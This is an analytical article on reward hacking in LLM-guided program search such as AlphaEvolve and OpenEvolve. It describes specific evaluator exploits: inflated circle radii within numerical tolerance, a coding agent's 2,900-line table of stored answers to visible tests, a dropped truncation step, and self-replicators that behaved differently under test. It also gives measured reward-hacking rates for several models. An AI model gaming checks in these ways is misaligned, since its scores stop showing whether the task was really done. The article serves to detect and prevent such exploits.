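# Detecting programs that pass automated evaluators by unintended routes in LLM-guided program search

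## How the search works and what counts as an unintended route

LLM-guided program search automatically finds algorithms and mathematical constructions. A large language model (LLM) proposes programs, separate code called the evaluator runs and scores each one, and the LLM uses the programs that score well to propose more. Google DeepMind built the two systems that established this approach, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues described FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, published in *Nature*. Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023), in *FunSearch*, presented it as the first system to make discoveries on open mathematical problems with LLMs. AlphaEvolve followed in May 2025, and its users have since applied it to problems from sphere packing to scheduling jobs in Google's data centres.

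The score guides the whole search. Nobody reads most of the programs, and a program can earn a high score in a way the designer of the search would reject, perhaps because the evaluator omits a check that seemed too obvious to write down. Authors call such a program a reward hack, an evaluation hack or cheating. "Evaluator exploit" is more neutral. The intended task is what the designer wants done, including the conditions that no test covers. An unintended route is a way of earning the score that violates the intended task.

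### Packing 26 circles

A small geometry problem is a good running example, partly because many groups have used it as a benchmark. The task is to place 26 circles in a square of side 1, without overlap, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Each candidate, a program proposed during the search, must output 26 triples (x_i, y_i, r_i) giving each circle's centre and radius. The evaluator must check that no radius is negative, that every circle stays inside the square (r_i ≤ x_i ≤ 1 − r_i, and the same for y_i), and that the centres of each of the 325 pairs of circles are at least r_i + r_j apart. It then returns the sum of the radii.

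A 5 × 5 grid of circles with radius 0.1 has a sum of radii of 2.5, and adding a small circle in one of the gaps raises it to about 2.5414. The best packing known before AlphaEvolve reached 2.634. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports 2.635, or 2.6358 with one more digit. Circles that do not overlap have a total area of at most 1, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of 26 radii must stay below √(26/π), about 2.877. The published improvement is 0.0018, or roughly 0.00007 per circle, so an evaluator that tolerates errors in the fourth decimal place can accept an invalid packing as a new record.

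### One cycle of the search

The user supplies a seed program, an evaluator and usually a plain-language description of the problem. The seed must run, but it can be crude. Novikov and colleagues allow single-line functions that return a constant. For the packing task, the grid with one extra circle would be enough. Two comment lines mark the start and end of each editable region (an "evolve block" in AlphaEvolve), and the search may change only the code between them. The rest is a fixed skeleton that connects the evolving pieces to the evaluator. The markers do not by themselves limit what the changed code does when it runs.

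The system begins each cycle by drawing a parent from a database of earlier programs, and it draws high-scoring programs more often. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports that OpenEvolve, an open-source reimplementation of AlphaEvolve, is set to take 70% of its draws from the top fifth of programs by score and 30% from the rest.

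The system then builds a prompt from the parent's code, its scores, several other programs from the database and instructions for proposing a change. In OpenEvolve, the other programs are the three with the highest scores and two chosen for diversity. Users can also add equations, papers or advice. The LLM returns a mutation, normally a list of passages to remove and their replacements. The original version of AlphaEvolve used two models for this step, the faster Gemini Flash for a wide range of ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro for occasional deeper ones (Google DeepMind, 2025).

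Next, the evaluator runs the new program and returns one or more numbers. Some evaluations take seconds and others take on the order of 100 compute-hours, so AlphaEvolve offers a cascade that gives candidates harder tests only after they do well enough on easier ones. The intended task can also include qualities that are hard to code into the evaluation function, such as simplicity. Users can have a second LLM grade these qualities and either add the grade to the scores or discard candidates that fall short.

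The program and its scores then enter the database, ready for selection. If the database kept only the current leader, it would soon fill with near-copies of that program, so AlphaEvolve borrows two ideas to prevent this. MAP-Elites, an older algorithm, keeps the best program of each of many types instead of just the best overall. Islands are separate populations that evolve side by side and only occasionally exchange programs. With the OpenEvolve settings, there are five islands in a ring, and the system copies the top 10% of each island to its neighbours after every 50 completed candidates. This migration can spread both good ideas and exploits from one population to the others.

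After many cycles, a high-scoring program is the result of a chain of edits. A candidate, its ancestors and its descendants form a lineage. AlphaEvolve's program for multiplying 4 × 4 matrices took 15 mutations, but shorter chains seem to be common. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four open-source systems, each with 100 iterations. The median path from the seed to the best program had a depth of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most of each run's budget went into branches that did not lead to the best program.

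### From single functions to coding agents

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve share this loop but differ greatly in scale. In the mutation step of FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve, the LLM only receives a prompt and returns code. Newer systems change this step. Vesper, built by Ishibashi and colleagues, hands the parent program to a coding agent, an LLM that can read files, run tests, look at the errors and try again over many steps.

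| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve | Vesper |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the search edits | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | whole files, up to hundreds of lines, any language | a repository, one branch per candidate |
| Source of a mutation | one LLM response | one LLM response | an agent session with tools |
| Typical number of proposals | millions | thousands | 87 to 742 per run in the packing experiments |
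| Information available to the model | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, scores, written context | the code base, test results and, optionally, a searchable record of past trials |

Open-source systems similar to AlphaEvolve mostly keep the single-response design. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduced one of them, an island-based framework that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks, so the technique is no longer confined to one company's models.

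Agents use more tokens per candidate but seem to reach higher scores. Ishibashi and colleagues gave OpenEvolve and Vesper the same model and the same budget of 40 million tokens on the packing task. OpenEvolve produced 1,510 candidates with a best score of 2.54142. That matches, to five decimals, the score of the grid with one small circle in a gap, so the search had probably settled on that arrangement. Vesper, run without its exploit check or its record of past trials, produced 452 candidates with a best score of 2.63599. The comparison covers only two runs per condition on a single task, so it is weak evidence for a general ranking of the designs.

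For someone designing an evaluator, the important difference between FunSearch and Vesper is how much the LLM can access. In FunSearch, the LLM writes a short function after seeing only earlier solutions. In Vesper, the initial branch contains both the algorithm and the evaluation code, and an agent can run the evaluation code while it works. Ishibashi and colleagues consider the risk of exploits especially high when agents can inspect and modify the evaluation infrastructure.

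The word "harness" has two senses. In *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics*, Bérczi (2026) uses it for the fixed code and test instances that define the mathematical problem. The harness H runs a program p and returns H(p) = (s(p), aux(p)), where s(p) is a score used for selection and aux(p) is auxiliary data such as the result on each instance. He warns that changing the editable region changes the search strategy, whereas changing the harness changes the meaning of the experiment. Ishibashi and colleagues use the word for all the infrastructure around the candidate program: the evaluator, test data, sandbox, prompts and program database. The wider sense suits a study of exploits better, since an unintended route can involve any of these parts.

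### False acceptance

Let E(p) be the score that evaluator E gives to program p, let t be the score at which p counts as a success, and let T(p) be true exactly when p does the intended task. A false acceptance is a program for which

E(p) ≥ t, but T(p) is false.

In the packing task, a program can pass by exploiting the tolerance for rounding errors. Suppose the evaluator allows an error of 0.0001 in each geometric condition. A program could take the old record packing, whose radii sum to 2.634, and enlarge every radius by 0.00005. Circles that touched would then overlap by 0.0001, and circles at the edge would stick out of the square by 0.00005, so every condition would still pass. The sum would grow by 26 × 0.00005 = 0.0013, to 2.6353. With t set at 2.635, the evaluator would report a new record, although the output is not a packing.

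Other cases are much cruder. When Ishibashi and colleagues ran Vesper with their stronger model and no exploit check, the highest recorded scores exceeded 10^10, in a problem where no valid answer can reach 2.9. Anyone who looked at the results would notice a score that large, but could mistake a false 2.6353 for a small advance.

The threshold t can change during a run, although the formula makes it look fixed. At the end of a run, t may be the published record. During the run, a candidate only has to score well enough to be drawn as a parent, and early on, when the whole population is weak, a low score is enough. A falsely accepted program can therefore influence the search long before its score approaches any record.

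T is harder still to pin down, because nobody has it as code (a designer who did would use it as the evaluator), and often the designer does not have it in mind either. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, many details of an experiment surface only after the first results come in, and subject experts spent months discovering the hidden constraints that would guide the system towards valid solutions. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), and they mention searches that drifted towards stable but trivial solutions the team had wanted to avoid. Such a result may satisfy every condition anyone had written down, so whether it is a false acceptance depends on a condition that the designer may have put into words only after seeing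 it.

None of this requires intent or learning by the language model. In the standard loop, the model's weights stay fixed and only the database changes. Suppose a mutation adds 0.00005 to each radius to use up small gaps left by a numerical optimiser. The model need not have had any information about the slack in the evaluator. Because the line raises the score, the program is more likely to be chosen as a parent, and its children inherit the line. Random typing errors could in principle start the same process, but far more slowly.

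An experiment by Novikov and colleagues supports the claim that selection itself improves results. When they switched off the evolutionary part of AlphaEvolve and repeatedly gave the model the same initial program, performance fell clearly on both test problems, decomposing matrix products and arranging touching spheres. Useful edits thus accumulate in the database while the model stays the same, but selection treats a harmful edit the same as a useful one with an equal score. Some variants also train the model during the search; Novikov and colleagues cite one by Surina and colleagues that uses reinforcement learning. In those variants, exploits could also affect the model's weights, but the mechanism doesn't depend on this.

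### What the designer wants to keep

A candidate for the packing task might contain no algorithm, only a list of 26 excellent centres and radii. Whether that counts as cheating depends on what the designer wants to get from the search.

If the designer wants a packing, the list is a complete success. Mathematicians mostly run AlphaEvolve to find such objects, in what Georgiev and colleagues call search mode. In this mode, each candidate program is a search heuristic. It receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is the score of the best object it finds. Early heuristics tend to make large improvements on poor starting points and later ones make small refinements, so the final object may depend on a whole series of heuristics, which can then be discarded. How a program found the object hardly matters as long as someone can check the object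 exactly.

AlphaEvolve's result on kissing numbers can be checked exactly. The kissing number in 11 dimensions is the largest number of unit spheres that can touch a central unit sphere without overlapping, and the previous best construction had 592. AlphaEvolve found 593 points with whole-number coordinates, none of them the origin, whose smallest distance from one another exceeds their greatest distance from the origin. A short lemma shows that such points yield a valid arrangement of spheres. Anyone can verify the inequality in integer arithmetic, without tolerances and without looking at the program. For matrix multiplication, Novikov and colleagues similarly ensured exactness by rounding every entry of a proposed decomposition to the nearest integer or half-integer during evaluation. Even when an exact check is possible, an evaluator that uses only floating-point arithmetic with a tolerance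 can accept an invalid object, and the error may go unnoticed until someone runs the exact check.

If the designer wants a program that packs n circles for any n, the list of 26 triples is useless, even with a perfect score. AlphaEvolve's generalizer mode aims to find such general programs. Its evaluator runs each candidate over a range of values of n and combines the results. Georgiev and colleagues used this mode to look for small Kakeya sets, which are sets in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction. They scored each construction on many large primes p and averaged the normalised sizes. One program gave three-dimensional sets of size p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 for all primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Testing a finite number of primes cannot show that the formula holds for all of them, so the team needed a proof, which two other AI systems supplied and formalised.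 In four dimensions, the mathematicians had to check the argument by hand.

Industrial heuristics raise the same issue, but with no prospect of a proof. AlphaEvolve evolved a short scoring function for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, using feedback from a simulator that replayed historical workloads. Such a program is valuable only for how it handles inputs that did not exist during the search. Novikov and colleagues tested the function on recent workloads not used in the search and, after deployment, found that it recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

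A third designer may care about speed or memory use. For the packing task, the goal might be the fastest solver that reaches 2.63. The stored list would win at once but be useless. The score is now a measurement of the program while it runs, so a program can gain as much from a fault in the clock as from a fault in the correctness test. Because there is no finished object to re-examine afterwards, one can only check the score by measuring again, preferably with different equipment. Novikov and colleagues report a 32% speed-up for a kernel (a low-level routine for accelerator chips) that computes attention, the central operation of most language models. They compared every modification with the original code on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs. For another kernel, they avoided most of the correctness problem by letting the search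 choose only how to cut a matrix product into tiles, which affects the runtime but not the result.

Finally, the designer may want to learn a general rule. Bérczi ran AlphaEvolve on three combinatorics problems, hoping to find conjectures that mathematicians could then prove. One problem concerns Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. Each square is either even or odd, and the conjecture is that for grids of even size, there are different numbers of even and odd squares. Bérczi looked for a small local change that turns even squares into odd ones and back, so that most squares would cancel in pairs and leave a small remainder to analyse. A program could score well without a general rule by storing a suitable partner for every test square. To make this harder, he tested each program on several randomly relabelled versions of the same instance and kept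 the worst score or something close to it, so that relying on arbitrary labels would lower the score.

These aims can overlap. The tiling heuristic has to be fast and work on matrix shapes the search never tried, and the Kakeya programs were interesting both as constructions and as hints for theory. But the designer has to decide on the aim before asking whether a candidate is an exploit, because T depends on the aim even when E is the same.

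### Bugs, overfitting and legitimate surprises

Asking where a program's score came from helps distinguish exploits from other false acceptances, and false acceptances from correctly accepted programs that only look suspicious.

Most bugs make a candidate program crash or return nonsense, and the evaluator gives it a low score. Some bugs survive because no test reaches them. For example, a packing program for general n might fail only at n = 1, which the evaluator never tests. That is a false acceptance if the intended task includes n = 1, but the bug doesn't raise the program's score, and an additional test would expose it without casting doubt on the rest of that score. In an exploit, the violation itself raises the score, so the advantage would disappear if the evaluator enforced the missing condition, as it does for the enlarged circles once the slack is removed. An accidental mistake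 that raises the score through a gap in the evaluator is therefore also an exploit.

Overfitting is a matter of degree. An overfitted program does the right kind of work but has adapted to the test inputs, so its score overstates how well it performs on other inputs. Pelleriti and colleagues measured this on ALE-bench, a set of programming-contest problems with public tests that the search can use and private tests for final scoring. They rescored 30 pairs of run and problem on the private tests. Two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve, another open-source system, lost 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

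A drop in score on new inputs shows that the public score was a poor guide, but not that the program broke a rule, because constants tuned too closely to a few examples can also cause one. A program can also exploit the evaluator without any drop if the exploit works on every input. For example, inflated radii that pass a lenient overlap test score just as well on new inputs. A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers is an extreme case of overfitting, and it is also an exploit if the task was to write an algorithm.

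Some candidates look suspicious but are legitimate. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4 × 4 complex matrices in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method, with a program whose loss function, the internal measure of error that guides its optimiser, had been rewritten. The new loss function added random noise to the target the program was supposed to reproduce, and included a term named "hallucination loss" that replaced values at random. This would alarm a reader watching for tampering, but the loss function was in the editable region and only directed the program's own search. The evaluator separately counted the multiplications in a decomposition with exact entries, so corrupting the internal target could improve the grade only by helping to find a better decomposition, and evidently it did not get in the way. The useful evidence was how the strange code connected to the score,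 since the strangeness alone would have suggested the wrong verdict. Legitimacy is seldom this easy to settle, and competent readers disagree about some programs.

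## Why selection finds and spreads exploits

The search keeps programs based only on their scores, although readers may disagree about whether a program is legitimate. This makes exploits likely in a long search, even if the language model very rarely writes one.

### Rare programs in large samples

Suppose that each candidate has a probability p of being an exploit, independently of the others. A run of n candidates then contains at least one exploit with probability

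1 − (1 − p)^n.

If one candidate program in 1,000 is an exploit, the chance of generating at least one exploit is 0.1% with a single candidate, about 63% with 1,000 candidates (1 − 0.999^1000), and 95% with 3,000. FunSearch generates millions of candidates, so even an exploit that occurs once in a million will probably turn up.

Real candidates are not independent, because many share a parent and because language models repeat themselves. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had a model rewrite a small program 300 times in a row and accepted every valid rewrite, so there was no selection. In 87% of these chains, over 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already occurred. A conventional mutation operator, which replaces random parts of a program, did not converge in this way. The programs were in a tiny language for steering an agent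 around a grid, and a model writing ordinary Python can probably produce more varied programs. Still, 1,000 candidates are likely to contain far fewer than 1,000 distinct ideas. A run may repeatedly produce an exploit that resembles code the model often writes, and even a run ten times as long may miss a less familiar one.

Exploits should therefore cluster in some runs, so the share of runs that end with one is easier to interpret than a rate per candidate. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) compared three search strategies, each with 40 independent runs of 200 iterations. One task was to order transactions so that a system finishes them as early as possible, but the evaluator did not check that the schedule included all of them. With the AdaEvolve strategy, two of the 40 runs found a program that scheduled only one transaction in every 100. The best such program scored 21,277,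 more than four times any earlier result. At that rate, a researcher would have had a 5% chance of seeing this exploit in one run and about a 15% chance in three.

The exploit also distorts the comparison between strategies. AdaEvolve has the highest average score per run, 4,766. But if both runs with the exploit scored about 21,277, the other 38 averaged about 3,900, below the average of either competing strategy.

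Exploits can be much more common when they take only a small edit. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes an example from a search for ways to save memory. A language model stores data about each token (a word or part of a word) as it reads a text, and the search looked for rules that discard most of this data with little loss of accuracy. In two of four OpenEvolve runs, a mutation removed the step that cut the list of tokens down to the required length. The resulting rule in each run discarded nothing, and the evaluator, which did not check the length, ranked it best. Both rules scored 95.6 on the full benchmark, against 95.7 without any compression. With the missing step restored, they scored 68.2 and 27.0.

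### How one exploit takes over

Once an exploit outscores every honest program, the rule for choosing parents spreads it. OpenEvolve, for example, draws 70% of parents from the top fifth of programs. In a population of 100, each of the top 20 programs has a 3.5% chance (0.7/20) of being the next parent, while each of the other 80 has about a 0.4% chance (0.3/80). At first, the exploit is no more likely to be chosen than the 19 honest programs in the top fifth. But its children usually inherit the exploit, so they also enter the top 20 and displace honest programs.

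To estimate the speed roughly, suppose that four in five children of an exploit inherit it, that every exploit outscores every honest program, and that the population stays at 100 by dropping the lowest scorer. With m exploits in the top 20, the next candidate adds another with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × m/20 = 0.028m, so the expected wait is 1/(0.028m) candidates. Summing the waits from m = 1 to m = 19 shows that exploits fill the top 20 after about 127 candidates. From then on, at least 70% of parents are exploits, and after roughly another 120 candidates no honest program is left.

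This rule uses only ranks, so the size of a program's lead doesn't affect how fast it spreads. A program with the false packing record of 2.6353, made by enlarging every circle slightly, would spread as fast as one that scored 10^10.

Other selection rules change how quickly an exploit spreads. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) describes a rule that ranks the programs and draws each with probability proportional to r^(−α), where r is its rank. In a population of 100, the top program gets 19% of the draws if α = 1 and 61% if α = 2, so an exploit that ranks first immediately has a large advantage. Greedy search is the extreme case, since it always develops the top program. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) notes that this commits all future mutations to a single lineage, and considers drawing from the best K programs instead. Drawing from the best K preserves some diversity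 among legitimate programs, but an exploit and its children can fill all K places.

Islands and MAP-Elites (the method that keeps the best program of each type) slow an exploit's takeover of the population but don't prevent it. In OpenEvolve's ring of five islands, an exploit at the top of one island is copied to the neighbouring islands, so it can reach all five in two migrations. Under MAP-Elites, a descendant of the exploit that belongs to a different type replaces that type's legitimate program if it scores higher. Exploits can also spread through prompts, because OpenEvolve shows the model the three highest-scoring programs along with the parent, and the model can copy an exploit from them into a legitimate lineage.

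Ishibashi and colleagues warn that an exploit that dominates parent selection makes the rest of the search effectively meaningless. Vesper therefore removes candidates flagged as exploits from the parent pool.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that selected an exploit over a genuine program. Coding agents wrote the software, and an outer search chose which version to develop further. One task was to write a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, the agent produced a 2,900-line table of stored answers to the visible tests. The search selected this table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Further work on the genuine compiler might have produced something useful, but the score did not measure that potential.

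### An inflated winner without an exploit

Random error in the scores can make the winner's score too high even when no program uses an exploit. Suppose that 1,000 programs all take exactly 100 milliseconds to run, and the evaluator times each of them once, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1 millisecond. The fastest measured time will on average be about 96.8 milliseconds, because the lowest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.24 standard deviations below the mean. The search would report a speed-up of about 3% although all the programs are equally fast. With ten programs, the winner's measured time would on average be only about 1.5 milliseconds too low.

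Programs usually differ in quality as well. If their true running times have variance τ² and the measurement error has variance σ², and both are normally distributed, then on average only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of the winner's measured lead over the mean is real, and the rest is measurement error. When the variances are equal, that fraction is half. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that conventional confidence intervals for a winner can also be too optimistic, since the winner has probably benefited from favourable noise. If two programs have the same average score, the one whose scores vary more is also more likely to set a record.

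Evaluating the winning program again corrects for luck, because the new measurement error is no more likely to favour that program than any other. An exploit usually survives, because the same evaluator accepts it again. The scheduling task involved both luck and an exploit. Each evaluation used a random workload, so Oved and colleagues evaluated the best program of each run again. This removed the advantage of a lucky workload, but the program that skipped 99 transactions out of 100 kept its score.

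Luck also differs from an exploit because children do not inherit it. It can still misdirect a search, since a lucky program keeps its recorded score and its place among the parents. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* that a single noisy comparison can derail the search that follows. Their system always builds on the highest-scoring version of a research agent, so a version that wins by luck can become the starting point for every later one.

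Readers often cannot tell from published results how much of a gain is luck. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit in which Yang and Shi examined 27 self-evolving systems for recommendation and ranking and found no reports of how much results on a sealed test set varied between sessions.

### Exploits before language models

Selection found exploits long before language models wrote programs. Researchers in evolutionary computation had mostly shared such cases informally until Lehman and colleagues collected them in 2020. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) continues this work with 26 cases from across machine learning.

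Dharna and colleagues also recall a 2001 experiment from the earlier collection, which Wilke and colleagues carried out with self-replicating programs. To keep replication from speeding up, the researchers tested every mutant in an isolated environment and discarded any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to stop replicating when they received the inputs typical of the test environment. Mutation and selection are enough to explain this, although Dharna and colleagues describe it as strategic behaviour that expressed an understanding of the test. A fast mutant that happened to stop replicating under test conditions passed the filter, and its descendants multiplied.

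Rainbow Teaming, one of the newer cases, combined evolutionary search with language models to find varied prompts that would make a target model give unsafe responses. The loop was similar to AlphaEvolve's, except that the candidates were prompts, and MAP-Elites stored the best ones for further mutation. The first version scored each prompt by the probability a classifier assigned to the response being unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that some prompts were so unusual that they misled the classifier as well as the target. The classifier began to label safe responses as unsafe, so the archive filled with prompts that did not work.

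The team replaced the score with a judge that compares responses, which Samvelyan says was more resistant to this kind of exploit. In the published version of *Rainbow Teaming* (2024), the classifier's probability no longer decides which prompts enter the archive, but it still influences which types of prompt the search works on, so a misleading score can waste effort.

### Measuring the rate

People collect cases like these because they are striking, so the cases cannot show how common exploits are. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a study listed for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, measured how often a visible score improves while the result that matters does not. Zhao and colleagues wrote the study before SpecBench, which reprints it in full.

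In each 100-step run, a language model proposed edits to a program, a public test scored them, and a tree search chose which versions to develop further. This is a form of LLM-guided program search, although it builds one tree of versions instead of maintaining several populations. The study ran each of three models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) three times on every combination of setting and task.

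The programs came from two benchmarks. In the 43 tasks from KernelBench, each program was a GPU kernel. The public score was the kernel's speed-up when run alone, and the private score was the training speed of whole models that used it. A run counted as reward hacking if the kernel was faster than the original when run alone but failed in training or did not speed it up. For the ten programming-contest problems from ALE-bench, the public score covered a limited set of test cases and the private score covered the full hidden set.

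Public gains came without private gains in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimisations and 46.8% of those on ALE-bench. These figures include runs in which the model criticised its own work. Without self-criticism, the rates were 78.5% on KernelBench and 44.1% on ALE-bench. The KernelBench rate varied by model, from 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex to 84.0% for Claude Opus 4.5.

The measure also counts ordinary overfitting, so these rates are not exploit rates as defined here. On ALE-bench, the study equates reward hacking with overfitting to the public cases. On KernelBench, a correct kernel can run faster on its own and still make no difference to training if the model spends little time in that routine. Other kernels counted as reward hacking do violate the intended task, for example by disabling the gradients that training needs. The measure can also miss exploits, since a program that passes both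 tests by an unintended route counts as a success.

According to the study's results section, the gap between success on the public test and real success on KernelBench grew from 26.4% at step 10 to 57.8% at step 100. The abstract calls these figures the percentage of reward hacking, but the results section's description fits better because the overall rate of reward hacking is well above 57.8%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps capture most of the legitimate gains, after which the search increasingly selects versions that improve only the public score. The growing gap is consistent with this explanation, but ordinary overfitting could also produce it.

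The self-critique intervention, called retrospection in the study, showed the model the history of edits and scores and asked whether the search was exploiting the benchmark. If the critique reported likely reward hacking, later prompts included this warning. The critique ran either with a fixed probability after each step or whenever the public score reached a new best.

| When the critique ran | Reward hacking on KernelBench | Reward hacking on ALE-bench |
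|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The low figure for a critique after 15% of steps is weak evidence for choosing that frequency, because there is no obvious reason why it should help when 10% and 20% do not. Running the critique after each new best score gave the lowest rate on KernelBench and the highest on ALE-bench. One likely weakness is that the critique changed only the prompts, so a flagged program kept its score and the search could still choose it as a parent.

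### Longer searches and stronger models

As a run gets longer, the probability that it contains at least one exploit cannot fall, but the probability that the final winner is an exploit can, because honest programs may eventually score higher. Whether they can depends partly on the scale of the score. In the packing task, an exploit can score far above anything an honest program could reach. In a test suite, the maximum is 100%, so an honest program can at least tie with an exploit.

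SpecBench found mixed evidence that longer searches widen the gap between visible and hidden test pass rates. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time and the hidden tests combine them, so the gap shows how far the visible score overstates the software's quality. The typical gap grew late in the search with two of the three search methods, but stayed fairly flat with the third, which keeps the best version so far. The worst gaps persisted throughout and often grew. Most of the gaps came from features that did not work together, and deliberate exploits were rare, so a growing gap here is mainly evidence of incomplete software.

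Stronger models had smaller gaps in SpecBench, whereas Ishibashi and colleagues found more exploits with their stronger model on the packing task. These results can both be right. A stronger model is better at writing complete software, which narrows the gap in SpecBench. It may also be better at finding faults in an evaluator, which helps it score higher when the score has no upper limit.

A reinforcement-learning case also suggests that better search finds more exploits. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to play the dungeon game NetHack, using rewards based on a language model's judgement of progress. On a task that required finding a character deep in the dungeon, the agent reached 40% success by learning to eat a monster that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations sometimes made a nearby monster look like that character, which triggered the reward. Earlier methods had not found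 this exploit. According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers speculated that their method explored the game more thoroughly.

The strongest counter-evidence comes from Srikanth and colleagues. Their system rewrites the code of an AI research agent and keeps a new version only if its solutions do better on hidden data. They tested successive versions on kernel tasks not used in selection, with a measure similar to that of the ICLR study. The rate of reward hacking fell from 55% for the original agent to 39% for an intermediate version and 32% for the final one. An agent that people had developed over two years scored 39%. The test covered only 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the fall from 55% to 32% amounts to nine cases. The experiment did not identify which changes caused the fall, but every code-writing prompt in the final agent included a reminder that a hidden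 test would score the model's solutions. The result suggests that many rounds of selection need not increase exploitation when the score used for selection is hidden from the agent's search.

These numbers are hard to generalise from. The same research group, at Weco AI, produced the ICLR study, SpecBench and the work on self-rewriting agents. The first two followed single searches for at most about a hundred steps, and none of the three measured exploits in a population of thousands of programs like AlphaEvolve's. Even with the same agent and models, the ICLR study found much higher rates on KernelBench than on ALE-bench, so a designer cannot assume either figure applies to a new evaluator.

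## Gaps in what the evaluator checks about the output

Many evaluator exploits violate a condition that the designer took for granted and never tested. A designer who wants a positive function may test it at a thousand points and assume that it stays positive between them. A designer who wants a compression program may measure only the quality of the result and assume that the program compresses the data at all. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in their work with AlphaEvolve and mention two sources: discrete approximations of conditions that should hold everywhere, and cheap language models that answer unreliably. Their notes on individual problems show how both arise.

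### Conditions tested only at sample points

Suppose the task is to find a function f that is never negative between 0 and 1. No evaluator can test infinitely many points, so this one tests the grid points 0, 1/k, 2/k and so on up to 1. The function

f(x) = cos(2πkx)

equals 1 at every grid point j/k, because cos(2πj) = 1 for every whole number j. Between neighbouring grid points it falls to −1 and rises again, so it is negative on half the interval. On the evidence of the grid, it is indistinguishable from a function that is always 1.

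A finer grid would expose this function, but a candidate could respond with a faster cosine. The check therefore needs a limit on how quickly the function can change. Suppose that the slope of f never exceeds L in either direction, and that neighbouring grid points are a distance h apart. Every x is then within h/2 of some grid point g, so

f(x) ≥ f(g) − Lh/2.

If the slope of f never exceeds L in magnitude and f is nonnegative at every point of a grid with spacing h, then f cannot fall below −Lh/2 anywhere. An evaluator that must exclude negative values can require f(g) ≥ Lh/2 at each grid point g. For the cosine, L = 2πk and h = 1/k, so the lower bound is −π, which is useless for a function that only varies between −1 and 1. With L = 10 and 1,000 grid intervals on [0, 1], the largest violation the grid can miss is 0.005. Reducing it to one millionth takes 5 million intervals, and in two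 dimensions the number of grid points is roughly the square of that.

L has to come from the problem itself or from a restriction on the candidates. It can't be estimated from the grid values, because the cosine has the same value at every grid point. Random sample points would catch the cosine quickly, since 20 of them would all miss its negative half only about once in a million attempts. But 99% of the time, even 10,000 random points would miss a violation that covers a millionth of the interval.

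The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried had a gap of this kind. They wanted a function f whose overlap with shifted copies of itself, ∫ f(x)f(x+t) dx, stays as large as possible for every shift t from 0 to 1, relative to the square of the function's total size. Mathematicians had already proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always ended up with a highly irregular one that exploited the numerical integration and scored above that limit.

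If they tried again, they would allow only bounded step functions with a fixed step width h. This restriction can close the gap completely. The overlap of such a function with its shifted copy changes linearly as the shift moves between multiples of h, so the smallest overlap must occur at a multiple of h or at an end of the range. The evaluator can then compute the true score from a finite number of sums.

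Sometimes the form of the candidates already limits the slope. In another problem, the candidates were polynomials with coefficients of 1 or −1, and the evaluator sampled their size at equally spaced points around the unit circle. By Bernstein's inequality, a polynomial of degree n with maximum size M on the circle changes by at most nM per unit of angle, so with K sample points the largest sampled value is at least M(1 − πn/K). For degree 100 and 10,000 points, the evaluator can underestimate the maximum by at most about 3%. The team later rechecked the results with more points.

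An evaluator can also leave a gap when it interpolates between samples. One of the 67 problems asks how few triangles a large network can contain when a given share ρ of all possible links is present. Each candidate returned 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each network's share of triangles against its share of links, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and rewarded a smaller area under the resulting curve. Every plotted point represented a possible network, but the points on the lines between them did not have to represent one.

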